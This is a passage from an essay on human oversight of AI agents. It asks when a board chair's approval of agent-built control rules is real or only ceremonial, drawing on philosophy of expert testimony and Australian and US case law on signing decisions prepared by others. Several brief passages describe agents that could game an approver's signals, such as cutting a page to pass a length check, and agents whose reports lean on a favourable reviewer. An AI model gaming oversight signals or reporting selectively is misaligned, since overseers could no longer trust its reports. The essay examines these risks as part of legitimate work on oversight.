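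The chair could similarly ask a second team of engineers to look for faults in every design, and vote against any design in which they reported one. If the team found faults in 6 of 10 unsound designs and raised false alarms about 5 of 90 sound ones, her discrimination would be about 0.54, the same as Approver B's, even though she understood none of the designs. She could also take warning from a failed simulation or the proposer's poor record.

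Premise 2 is therefore false as stated. A defender could repair it by saying that an approver can judge a proposal only if she has some way to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. But then premise 3 must change too, because an approver who can't follow a decision may still have such a way. Whether her approval is ceremonial depends on which signs of soundness she can get and how good they are.

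Even a layperson would have had plenty of reasons to reject the agents' two research papers. Each agent had a second AI system review its drafts, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance in repeated rounds of revision. It also raised many of the faults that the human authors raised later. A layperson who knew only its verdicts would have rejected both papers. So would someone who checked only their length, since both ran onto a tenth page and the conference allows nine.

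Unlike the critical reviews, an outside tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents mentioned this in their final reports as important context. The human authors knew which of the drafts' faults were fatal, but a layperson would have had to decide which reviewer to believe. Reading the critical reviews might not have helped, because according to Kirgis and colleagues, those reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious.

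A sign can also stop working once the proposer knows about it. An agent told to keep to nine pages could cut a page without improving the research, and the clerk would then have no reason to reject the paper. The chair's second team is a better safeguard than a page limit because a design has to survive a search for real failures. But she would need to know that the team worked independently of the agents and had the time and data to search properly.

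If the chair always votes as the second team advises, the team makes the decision, and her consent adds nothing to its verdict. Danaher has a similar worry about human review of algorithms. He argues that citizens and courts would have to rely on experts to explain how an algorithm worked and would seldom feel confident enough to challenge them, so power would pass from the algorithms to the experts. The chair keeps some power if she chose the team, can replace it, and decides what to do when its findings conflict with other evidence. To do this, she has to understand the signs she relies on, even if she never understands the design.

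### Understanding part of a decision

Premise 3 treats understanding a decision as all or nothing, but the chair understands only some parts of the new rules. Danaher allows for this when he says that citizens need to understand more than a system's general purpose but not all its details.

The computer scientist Jérémie Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes what someone can do from that middle position. AI systems built a whole mobile app for him. He knew neither the programming language nor the platform's conventions, but he knew exactly what people should be able to do with the app. The systems gave a reason for every choice and sent screenshots, and he checked whether each task in his specification worked. When some text was too small, he explained that users had to be able to read the screen in a second, and the systems could apply that principle to later screens.

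Lumbroso distinguishes a decision from a rubber stamp by whether it comes with a condition under which it would have gone otherwise. He acknowledges that his own oversight was limited. He could verify the reasons that concerned the app's purpose, but he could only read and question those that concerned its code, and someone else would have had to verify them. If the app had stored its users' passwords without protection, for instance, every task might still have worked and every screenshot might have looked right. He offers the episode as an illustration, not as evidence that the method works in general.

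A single figure for discrimination can hide this kind of gap. Suppose the six unsound proposals Approver B refuses all have faults in their effects on customers, which she can see, and the four she accepts all have faults deep in the settings, which she can't. Her overall discrimination is still about 0.54. Against faults in the effects it is about 0.94, since she accepts 85 of the 90 sound proposals and none of the six unsound ones. Against faults in the settings, she does slightly worse than Approver A, who reads nothing. Her discrimination there is about −0.06, because she accepts all four unsound proposals and refuses five of the sound ones.

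Partial understanding can also lead an approver to refuse things she should accept. Danaher, citing a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen, reports that highly ranked players could be a handicap in human-computer chess teams because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. B's five mistaken refusals might have the same cause, if she notices that a design is odd but can't see why it works.

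Even specialists with a general grasp of their field may not reach consistent verdicts. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. Some of that disagreement is probably about taste, since researchers can differ over whether a correct result is interesting. But the committee members could follow most of what they read, so being able to follow a proposal does not guarantee that a reviewer can tell whether it is good.

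Given this objection, the argument still holds for some faults but not for others. The chair can judge whether customers should put up with more short outages in exchange for fewer long ones, and when she votes on that ground, her authority is genuine. But she cannot see a flaw that appears only when a heatwave coincides with the loss of one particular line. Unless somebody gives her a sign of that flaw, her approval is ceremonial with respect to it.

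## The argument that principals may rely on experts they cannot follow

The grid operator's board relied on the company's engineers when it approved the current control rules, and hardly anyone would say the engineers had taken over the company. People who think the chair may approve the new rules without understanding them can argue from cases like this one.

1. Patients, ministers and owners rightly rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow.
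2. In doing so, they keep their authority.
3. Nothing relevant sets AI agents apart from these experts.

If all three premises are true, the chair may rely on the agents as she once relied on the engineers, and her authority is as genuine now as it was then. Premise 3 needs evidence about AI, but the first two are about people, so we can test them on doctors, mechanics and engineers.

### Believing on someone else's word

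In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended the kind of reliance that premise 1 describes. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he did not have the evidence for either. He had struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He still thought these beliefs were rational. On his account, a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. Her reasons are about the expert, for instance that he has investigated the question for years, and they can be good even if she could not carry out the investigation or assess or understand its results.

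Hardwig argued that if beliefs based on the word of experts were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because more of the relevant evidence would be out of their reach.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper on short-lived particles that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 suitable events. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the underlying theory if the result had required it.

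Neither the person asked to approve that paper nor anyone she appointed in her place could have understood all of it, however hard they worked. If people should never approve what they do not fully understand, nobody should approve the results of a large experiment.

Hardwig is less optimistic about a layperson's ability to find a good expert. He says she might spot an obvious quack, but she would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent. She can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on their judgment.

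### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman objected that Hardwig made trust in experts sound blind. He set out five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and their track records. A novice could use this evidence if, for example, the operator's engineers call a design sound and an outside consultant calls it dangerous.

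The chair could listen to the consultant and the engineers argue. She could not check most of what they said about the settings, but she might notice that the consultant answered every point the engineers made and that they could not answer his. Goldman thinks she could reasonably infer from this that the consultant knows more. The inference is risky because a practised debater can give the same impression.

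She could also find out how many other experts agree with each side and how their profession rates them. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what the field considers fundamental. But counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent of each other.

Suppose nine in ten designs are sound, so the odds that a new one is sound are 9 to 1. A reviewer approves 90 percent of sound designs and 30 percent of flawed ones. Her approval is three times as likely if the design is sound, so it raises the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. Approval from a second reviewer who is equally good and works independently would raise them to 81 to 1, or about 99 percent. If the second reviewer copies the first, the odds stay at 27 to 1, and fifty more copyists would not change them. Goldman shows that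 a second reviewer's approval also leaves the odds unchanged if he agrees with the first only some of the time, but is as likely to agree when the design is flawed as when it is sound.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for an outsider to notice.

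Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can sometimes check an expert's answers to questions the novice couldn't answer, because a question that only experts can answer now may be one that anybody can answer later. When Goldman was writing, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one.

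Distinguishing a good expert from a very good one takes a long record. A team whose designs work 90 percent of the time has only about a 1.5 percent chance of producing forty successes in a row, so a board that has seen forty can be fairly confident that its team's success rate is higher than 90 percent. But a team whose designs work 95 percent of the time would produce the same record about one time in eight, so the board cannot rule out that rate.

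### When the customer never sees the result

Goldman's examples of checkable experts include people who repair cars and air-conditioning systems, because a novice can see that a broken machine works again. But the novice can't tell from this whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still good. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer cannot readily judge even after the purchase. Economists now call such products and services credence goods, and the usual examples are repairs and medical treatment.

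A seller of credence goods can do more work than the customer needs, do too little, or charge for work he never did. In a field experiment in Switzerland, Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 percent recommended treatment.

Control rules are partly a credence good. If the lights stay on for five years, the board may not know whether the rules are good or have just not been tested. If there is a blackout, the board may not know whether another design would have prevented it.

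Economists have studied what keeps the sellers honest. One safeguard is liability, which makes sellers pay if they fail to solve the problem. Another is verifiability, which lets the customer at least see what work the seller did. Customers can also pay one expert to diagnose the problem and another to fix it, so the first gains nothing by exaggerating.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested several safeguards in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a large effect, but verifiability and letting sellers build a reputation had little. Competition lowered prices but did not make up for a lack of liability.

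Premise 1 therefore depends on whether experts are checked and held accountable. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning still has good grounds to rely on him if a medical board examined him, his hospital tracks his results and he would be liable for negligence. Without such safeguards, the same trust could be foolish. A company's board should be wary of engineers whose designs nobody tests and who lose nothing if they are wrong, however confident they sound.

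### Whether an expert's word should replace one's own reasons

Once the chair has found a good expert, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Joseph Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski think an authority's word should pre-empt her own reasons. She may remember her reasons, but the authority's word should replace them rather than be weighed against them.

Raz's argument, which Jennifer Lackey examines in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), is about error rates. Suppose an adviser judges 98 percent of designs correctly, the chair judges 60 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about roughly 40 of every 100 designs, and the adviser will be right in about 39 of those cases. If the chair gives her own opinion enough weight to override the adviser in some of them, she will nearly always be wrong when she does so, and she can match the adviser's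 record only by deferring every time.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects predicted whether a light would flash green or red. If it flashes green 75 percent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green only about three times in four, so they are right about 62 percent of the time.

Lackey replies that a person could do as well as the rats without discarding her own reasons, by treating the expert's word as evidence that always outweighed everything else. She could do even better by following the expert except when she knew he was wrong. In the earlier example, the chair would be right and the adviser wrong on about one design in every hundred. She could benefit from her own judgement if she could recognise those designs, but she would need her own reasons to do so.

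Zagzebski says a patient may stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey asks how the instruction could seem absurd to a patient who had set aside everything else she knew. According to Christoph Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Grundmann answers that laypeople can still use reasons from outside the expert's field, such as an error in logic. A patient can reject the pill instruction this way, since anyone can calculate that 4,000 an hour is more than one a second. Such reasons would not help her detect a dose that was ten times too high but easy to swallow.

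Jäger objects on different grounds. He argues that good teachers want their pupils to understand where their own reasons are right and where they go wrong, rather than discard those reasons and adopt the teacher's view. He calls an expert who helps people in this way a Socratic authority, after Plato's Socrates, who advanced other people's understanding without claiming to know the answers himself. Unlike Lackey, Jäger accepts that pre-emption may be appropriate in some cases, such as when a layperson is clueless and knows that the expert is highly reliable.

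He also tells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński about learning to fly. Bocheński had carefully calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet on a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński was probably sensible to do as he was told, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. If he had heard a storm warning that morning, he would have been wrong to assume that the instructor had heard it too.

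Lackey's view suits a board better than Zagzebski's, because members often know things their engineers do not, such as which of the small blocks contains a dialysis clinic. The two views differ little on the settings themselves, though. A member with a hunch that one of several thousand settings is too high should give it almost no weight.

### Approver C

Someone who followed Raz's advice completely would resemble a third approver, C. Like Approver A, she accepts every proposal without understanding it. But she puts her effort into choosing an adviser, and finds one whose proposals are sound 98 percent of the time.

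| | Approver B | Approver C | B with C's adviser, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 85 of 90 | 98 of 98 | 92.6 of 98 |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 4 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 0.8 of 2 |
| Discrimination | about 0.54 | 0 | about 0.54 |

C approves two unsound proposals in every hundred, half as many as B, and rejects no sound ones. Yet her discrimination is zero, because she approves sound and unsound proposals at the same rate. So a company could be safer with an approver who can't tell sound proposals from unsound ones than with one who often can.

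C's advantage comes from receiving better proposals. If B worked with C's adviser and kept her own habits, she would refuse, on average, 1.2 unsound proposals and 5.4 sound ones in every hundred. Her refusals would be worthwhile only if accepting an unsound proposal did more than about four and a half times as much harm as refusing a sound one. That may well be true for a grid operator, but a firm choosing office software would probably do better to act as C does.

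C's skill is in choosing people. Suppose the other candidate for the job would have sent sound proposals only 70 percent of the time. By choosing the better candidate, C kept 28 unsound proposals in every hundred from reaching her desk. But her judgement has no effect on what he decides, and she will sign his two unsound proposals in every hundred as readily as the 98 sound ones.

### Reliance that gives authority away

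C shows that premise 1 can be true when premise 2 is false. It is rational for her to rely on the adviser, but her own assessment no longer affects which proposals go ahead. People sometimes give up authority in this way on purpose. A minister may put her shares in a blind trust, in which a trustee buys and sells for her without telling her what she owns. This is a sensible way to avoid conflicts of interest, and it works because she no longer controls the shares.

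Hardwig accepted that relying on experts has this drawback. When a layperson talks to an expert, he wrote, "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party". The layperson can raise objections, but the expert judges them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. But Hardwig thought she could rationally refuse to defer if, for example, the expert was lying, had a stake in the outcome or was covering for his colleagues. Charles Willard, in *Authority* (1990), saw a similar dilemma for public decision-makers. They can't avoid depending on experts, and deferring is normally rational, but it cuts off debate.

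Lackey says that jurors would be largely superfluous if they had to accept whatever an expert witness told them. In practice, both sides may call experts, and jurors weigh the experts' testimony along with the rest of the evidence.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that C keeps her authority because she can dismiss the adviser. Many owners want no more authority than that. But this works only if she keeps checking his results and can find somebody better. If the share of sound proposals fell from 98 to 70 percent, and C reviewed his record only after every hundred proposals, she could sign about 30 unsound ones before she noticed, and dismissing him would not undo them. C has real authority over the appointment, but her approval of each proposal is ceremonial as long as she accepts whatever he sends.

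### Choosing the ends and leaving the means

Patients usually decide more than who will treat them. Someone with cancer of the larynx may choose radiotherapy to keep her voice, even if surgery would give her a better chance of living longer. She doesn't need to understand how either treatment works to decide how much her voice matters to her.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a similar division of labour for democracies. Citizens choose the society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. He argues that citizens can rule without understanding the means, provided the others faithfully pursue those aims. The grid operator's board could likewise decide that hospitals should lose power last and that no district should be without power for more than four hours, and leave the settings to the engineers.

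Aims and means are often hard to separate. The settings might cut off the harbour before the university, even though no board member decided that students mattered more than dockworkers. The board can only choose between aims that somebody has presented to it, and the person who designs the means may be the first to see that there is a choice.

The board would also need to know whether the engineers were pursuing its aims. In a 2012 essay, Christiano suggested that part of the answer is overlapping understanding. A politician may know much less economics than her advisers but enough to question them, and journalists may know enough to question her. In the company, the chief engineer might follow most of what the control team does, and the chair might follow most of what the chief engineer reports. Nobody in this chain understands everything, but each person can ask the next for reasons, so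 the chair's reliance on the control team is not the blind deference that Lafont objects to. The chain protects the board only if it has no gaps. If the chief engineer can't follow the settings either, the chair learns nothing about them by questioning him.

### Heeding an expert while still reasoning

The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku suggest another way to rely on a superior source without simply deferring to it. They imagine a harmless AI system that thinks better than people in every respect. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described a principle that people should defer to such a system whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true. Others worry that people who stop making judgements will lose their practical wisdom, which takes practice to develop.

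Tsai and Ku think people can have most of what both sides want if they heed the system. A person who heeds it forms her own judgement, tries to understand the system's answer and the reasons for it, and compares that answer with her own. If they differ, she takes the system's superiority seriously, but she still makes the decision.

Heeding would keep people in practice, which matters because an expert can become unavailable or prove unreliable. Lackey warns that someone who has relied entirely on an authority and then loses faith in it will have missed many chances to gather her own evidence. A chair who had thought about each design before reading the adviser's view would be better prepared to manage without him.

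It is less clear that heeding the system's advice would preserve the principal's authority. If she always gives way when they disagree, her reasoning makes no difference to the outcome. If she sometimes keeps to her own view, then by Raz's calculation she will usually be wrong, unless she does so only when she knows something the system doesn't. Heeding the advice also requires her to understand the system's reasons, but she relies on the system because she can't understand them.

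Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, takes up Tsai and Ku's scenario and argues that people could not hand moral decisions to AI agents in any case, because the agents cannot bear responsibility for them. This would give people a motive to stay involved, but not the ability to judge what they approve. If a flawed design blacks out the city, customers will blame the board, whether or not any member could have seen the flaw.

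## What courts require of people who sign decisions prepared by others

People harmed by a decision sometimes argue in court that the person who signed it did not really make it. Judges then have to say when signing a decision counts as making it. They have done so for ministers, company directors and people who act through agents, all of whom routinely sign what others have prepared.

When someone challenges a decision that others prepared, the court rules on whether it stands or whether the person who signed it must pay for the harm. The court does not measure how often the signer would have accepted a bad proposal, so a decision can be lawful even if she could not have spotted a flaw in it. But judges do say what she had to know and do, and their rules depend on assumptions about whoever wrote the papers.

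### What the department left out

The starting point in Australia is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal people, but his report underestimated what the grant would cost a mining company with a uranium deposit there. The company had not told the commissioner everything about the deposit, but it later wrote to the government to correct the report. When a new minister took office and had to decide on the grant, his department left the correction out of its brief to him.

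Chief Justice Gibbs wrote that nobody could expect a minister to read all the relevant papers, and that he could reasonably rely on a summary from his department. But if the summary left out a material fact, meaning a non-trivial one that he was bound to consider, then he had not considered it and his decision was unlawful. The minister lost the case, although he could not have known from the summary that anything was missing.

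This rule gives a minister's department a reason to write complete summaries and gives a remedy to anyone harmed by an incomplete one, but it does not make the minister better at noticing bad summaries. Justice Brennan limited the rule to the salient facts, the ones that give a matter its "shape and substance", so officials need not pass on every detail they know.

The rule also applies only to facts that somebody could have put in the summary. Suppose the grid operator's engineers knew that the new control rules would fail if a particular line was lost during a heatwave, and didn't tell the board. A court that judged boards as it judges ministers would probably invalidate the decision because of that omission. If nobody had discovered the flaw, the engineers would have left nothing out, and the decision would stand.

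### The sealed envelopes

Parliament can require more of a minister than this. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a decision by Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, to ban construction of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years. The heritage protection law required him first to consider a report by Cheryl Saunders, a law professor, and all of the roughly 400 public representations that came with it. His office received the representations the day before he made the decision, and most of them were in Canberra while he was in or near Sydney. An adviser read them and assured him that the report adequately reflected them.

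The court held that this was not enough. Chief Justice Black wrote that to consider a document, a person must direct "an active intellectual process" at it, and that the minister had to direct it at the representations, not at another document that somebody thought reflected them. Two appendices came in sealed envelopes marked not to be read by men, because they described secret traditions of Aboriginal women. The minister left them unopened, and his adviser, a woman, read them and told him that nothing in them contradicted the report. Black thought that this was not enough either, because the law made no exception for secret material.

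Black allowed the minister's staff to sort the letters, group identical ones and, in some cases, summarise technical material such as legal and financial documents. But some people had made their point with photographs, and he thought the minister had to see those for himself. Black was therefore most willing to let others summarise the kind of material that laypeople find hardest to follow. That makes more sense if the purpose of the duty is to give members of the public a hearing than if it is to catch technical mistakes.

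The judges were less clear about summaries in general. Justice Kiefel wrote that a mere summary would not be enough, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. But she also wrote that he need not read each representation personally if his staff gave him a full account of their contents. The High Court settled which of these was the general rule almost thirty years later.

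### Forty-three minutes

Meanwhile, the courts had begun to consider how much time decision-makers spent on their decisions. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, judges set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men, Mr Taulahi and Mr Carrascalao, because of legal errors, and ordered the men's immediate release from detention. Officials had expected to lose and were preparing papers so that the minister could cancel the visas again before the men were released. He did so that evening, at 8:18 and 8:25 pm.

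The men challenged the new decisions in the Federal Court of Australia in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). The judges used emails to work out how long the minister could have spent on the papers. His office had received about 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao at 7:37 pm and about 330 on Mr Taulahi at 7:43. They allowed five minutes for printing, which left him at most 43 minutes for both cases. If he dealt with Mr Taulahi first, he had no more than about 13 minutes for Mr Carrascalao.

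The court held that this was too little time for the active intellectual process the law required, and it set aside both cancellations. The minister had signed his officials' draft reasons unchanged. They were full of statements that he had "noted", "considered" or "had regard to" various matters. The judges said each statement should describe something that had gone on in his mind, and forming so many states of mind would have taken him considerable time.

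The judges did not set a minimum reading speed. They considered how much the decisions mattered to the men and their families, and that neither man had a right to be heard beforehand. They also allowed for the minister's earlier work on both cases, though he had done it seven or eight months before. Neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in their conclusion. They stressed that they were not saying whether he should have cancelled the visas.

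The dispute in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), a Federal Court of Australia case, was about when the minister had started reading. Frederick Chetcuti had moved to Australia from Malta at the age of two and had served 24 years for murdering his wife. Staff put about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 one morning. At 10:14, the minister's office learned that a court had quashed his earlier decision to cancel Chetcuti's visa, and at 10:25 he signed a new one. The minister's lawyers accepted that eleven minutes would have been too short, and a judge had needed more than twenty to read just one of the attachments. But the lawyers argued that the minister could have started reading at 9:16, while he waited for the court's ruling.

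Two of the three judges concluded that he probably hadn't. They relied heavily on a sentence in the form he signed, which stated that he had considered all the information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf. There was no such information, because nobody had told Chetcuti that the minister was about to decide, and the two judges thought a minister who had read the papers properly would have noticed. The third judge, Justice O'Callaghan, thought the minister's failure to delete a stock phrase was no evidence of how long he had spent on the case. He thought the minister had probably started early, since the minister knew the earlier decision was about to be overturned.

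Signing too quickly can prove that someone did not consider the papers, but taking a long time can't prove that she understood them. A minimum review time would therefore guard against approval fatigue, but it would not help the chair of the grid operator's board understand the settings.

### The 213 pages the minister did not read

The High Court of Australia decided in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) whether a minister may read only a summary. Joseph McQueen, an American citizen, lost his visa automatically under a law about people who fail a character test, and he asked the minister to restore it. He and his supporters sent in letters, certificates and medical information. With other material, including a parole board's finding that he would not be an unacceptable risk to the community, this came to 213 pages. Officials condensed the case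 into a 13-page submission and added 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing him. The minister refused after reading only those 28 pages.

Two lower courts found for McQueen. They reasoned that the minister could have let an official decide, in which case McQueen could have appealed to a tribunal. By choosing to decide personally, the minister had made the written plea McQueen's only chance to persuade anybody, so the minister ought to read it. One of their examples was a handwritten passage about what McQueen's children meant to him. The judges thought that seeing it in his own script might give a reader quite a different impression.

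All seven High Court judges disagreed. They accepted that the minister had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" the representations, a phrase from an earlier case. Here that meant he had to consider the facts and arguments in them and appreciate who was making them. He could then give them whatever weight he thought right. But the law did not prescribe how he should learn what the representations said. He could rely on a summary alone, provided it was accurate and gave a full account of their essential content.

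McQueen's lawyers did not identify anything false in the summary or any representation that it left out. The High Court treated the handwriting and the repeated pleas as elaboration, not essential content, and pointed out that any summary loses something. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, who wrote separately, added that the person challenging a decision must identify what the minister missed, and that it must be so important that without it he could not be said to have considered the representations at all.

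The court also relied on an English view of what a minister knows. In *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment*, decided by the House of Lords in 1980, objectors to a motorway had wanted to question officials about their methods of forecasting traffic. Lord Diplock said that a department's collective knowledge, "technical as well as factual", counts as the minister's own. In law, then, a minister can know how to forecast traffic without being able to say anything about it. This rule establishes who is responsible for the knowledge, but not whether the minister could use it to reject a bad forecast. The High Court also accepted that the department's mistakes count as the minister's.

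McQueen did not dispute the rule on drafted reasons. A minister may adopt reasons that officials thought of and wrote for him if they "actually represent why" he decided as he did. If the minister had refused McQueen to please a newspaper and then signed 15 pages about risk to the community, those reasons would have been false, however sensible they were. A court would rarely find out, because the signed document is usually the best evidence of why a minister made a decision.

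The three immigration cases are easier to compare side by side.

| | Taulahi and Carrascalao | Chetcuti | McQueen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers given to the minister | about 700 pages | about 130 pages | 241 pages |
| Summaries and draft reasons alone | 41 pages | 18 pages | 28 pages |
| Most time he could have spent | 43 minutes | 11 minutes, on the majority's finding | not in dispute |
| Outcome | both cancellations set aside | cancellation set aside | refusal upheld |

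The minister lost the first case and won the last, which may seem odd, since a quick reader could get through 41 pages in 43 minutes. In the first, officials had asked him to record his decision "after considering all of the material", and the court thought he at least had to decide whether he needed to read the attachments. In Chetcuti's case, the minister's lawyers did not claim that the summary was enough, apparently because the reasons he had signed implied that he had read much more.

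The reasons in McQueen's case also included a statement that the minister had considered the documents McQueen sent. The High Court of Australia said that nobody should now accept that statement as accurate, but it upheld the decision. It did not overrule *Carrascalao*, and drew on that judgment's account of when summaries are not enough: when they are materially deficient, when they fail to convey the force of an argument, or when officials have advised the minister to read something personally. Even so, a minister who signs quickly now has a better defence than in 2017.

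The rule that an accurate and complete summary suffices works only if somebody can check the summary. McQueen could, because he had written some of the 213 pages himself, his lawyers had the rest, and they could go through the summary line by line. The minister did not need to detect omissions himself, because McQueen, the person most likely to suffer from one, could detect it and take it to court. Customers who lose power under the grid's new rules did not write the settings and could not tell what the two-page explanation leaves out.

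### The Secretary who must hear

American courts begin from a similar principle but are much less willing to examine whether an official followed it. In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that firms at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The firms said that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear." He meant that the person who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence, though an examiner could take it and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it.

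The case then went back for trial, where the Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had dipped into the record, which included some 10,000 pages of testimony, to get its drift. He had also read the firms' brief and discussed the proposed findings with the officials who had drafted them. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the justices declined to say whether he had read enough. They said it was not a court's function to probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required.

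They still struck down the Secretary's order. The officials who wrote the findings came from the part of the department that had argued for lower fees, and the firms never had a proper chance to see and answer what those officials told him. The problem was how he received his advice, not how well he understood it. If the person who summarises a dispute has taken a side in it, the decider hears one party's account, and the other party needs a chance to correct it.

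By 1941 the dispute had reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have had to answer questions about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Nobody may question a judge that way, and Frankfurter thought an official who decides cases deserved the same respect. He also had a practical point, since a secretary who had to explain in court how he had reviewed the record for every order would have little time to review the next one.

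The protection has limits. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that judges may question officials if there is strong evidence of bad faith, or if the record doesn't otherwise explain the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary of Commerce had said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had wanted it for some time before anyone suggested that reason, and the Court concluded that the reason was contrived. This is close to the Australian rule that a minister's drafted reasons must be his real ones.

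Still, the two countries would treat a hasty signature differently. The Australian judges used emails to reconstruct the minister's evening and held his silence against him. An American court would normally presume that an official had done his job, and would rarely let the people he had harmed ask him how long he took. The American rule therefore depends more on the procedure before the signature, especially whether those affected could respond to what his advisers told him.

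### Selling a company in two hours

Directors can be personally liable to shareholders for approving something carelessly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts normally refuse to second-guess a business decision if the directors made it in good faith and informed themselves first. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which directors lost that protection because they had not informed themselves.

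Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980, he negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker at $55 a share and called a board meeting with one day's notice. He spoke for about twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the deal or study of the company's value, and no chance to study the merger agreement. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a reception he was hosting, and there was no evidence that he or any other director had read it.

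The $55 price was well above the previous day's closing share price of about $37. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless found the directors grossly negligent, by a vote of three to two. They had not asked how Van Gorkom arrived at $55. He had proposed the figure to Pritzker himself, based on calculations of what a buyer could afford to borrow, not what Trans Union was worth. The dissenters thought the majority had underrated the board, whose outside members knew the company well and included several chief executives and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school.

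The board had to decide whether the company was worth more than $55 a share, and it could not tell that from a premium of nearly 50 percent. The directors may have had enough business experience to judge a valuation, but nobody had given them one. Similarly, the grid operator's board might understand everything in the agents' two pages and still lack the most important figure.

The directors also claimed that they had relied on reports. Delaware's company statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or committees. It gives the same protection for relying on outside advisers, if the company selected them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes that the matter is within their professional competence. The court accepted that a report could be oral but held that Van Gorkom's remarks did not qualify, because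 he hardly knew the terms of the agreement he was describing. It also said that the statute does not protect blind reliance.

The statute's test is whether the expert is competent in the subject and whether the company chose him carefully. The director does not have to be able to follow his analysis. Approver C, who accepts whatever her adviser proposes but takes great care in choosing him, would be in a strong position under this test. She might lose the statute's protection if she ignored an obvious problem, such as her adviser not having read the contract. The text refers to officers, employees, committees and other persons, so an AI agent's report would not obviously qualify.

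*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) shows how far the protection can reach. Disney's board had approved an employment contract for its new president, Michael Ovitz, who left after 14 months with about $140 million. The board had relied on a compensation expert, who later said that neither he nor the directors had worked out what Ovitz would receive if the company dismissed him early through no fault of his own. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that this information was material and that the board could have obtained it. But it held that the shareholders' complaint, as drafted, did not overcome the directors' reliance on the expert.

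The court listed ways shareholders could overcome the directors' reliance on an expert. They could show, for example, that the directors had not really relied on the expert, had reason to doubt that the subject was within his competence, or had chosen him carelessly. They could also show that the issue was so obvious that the board was grossly negligent in missing it, whatever the expert advised. This last exception concerns the directors' own understanding, but only of matters no competent board would miss.

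Since 1986, Delaware has allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. *Carrascalao* had a more immediate effect, because the court ordered the two men's release.

### Accounts that directors must understand themselves

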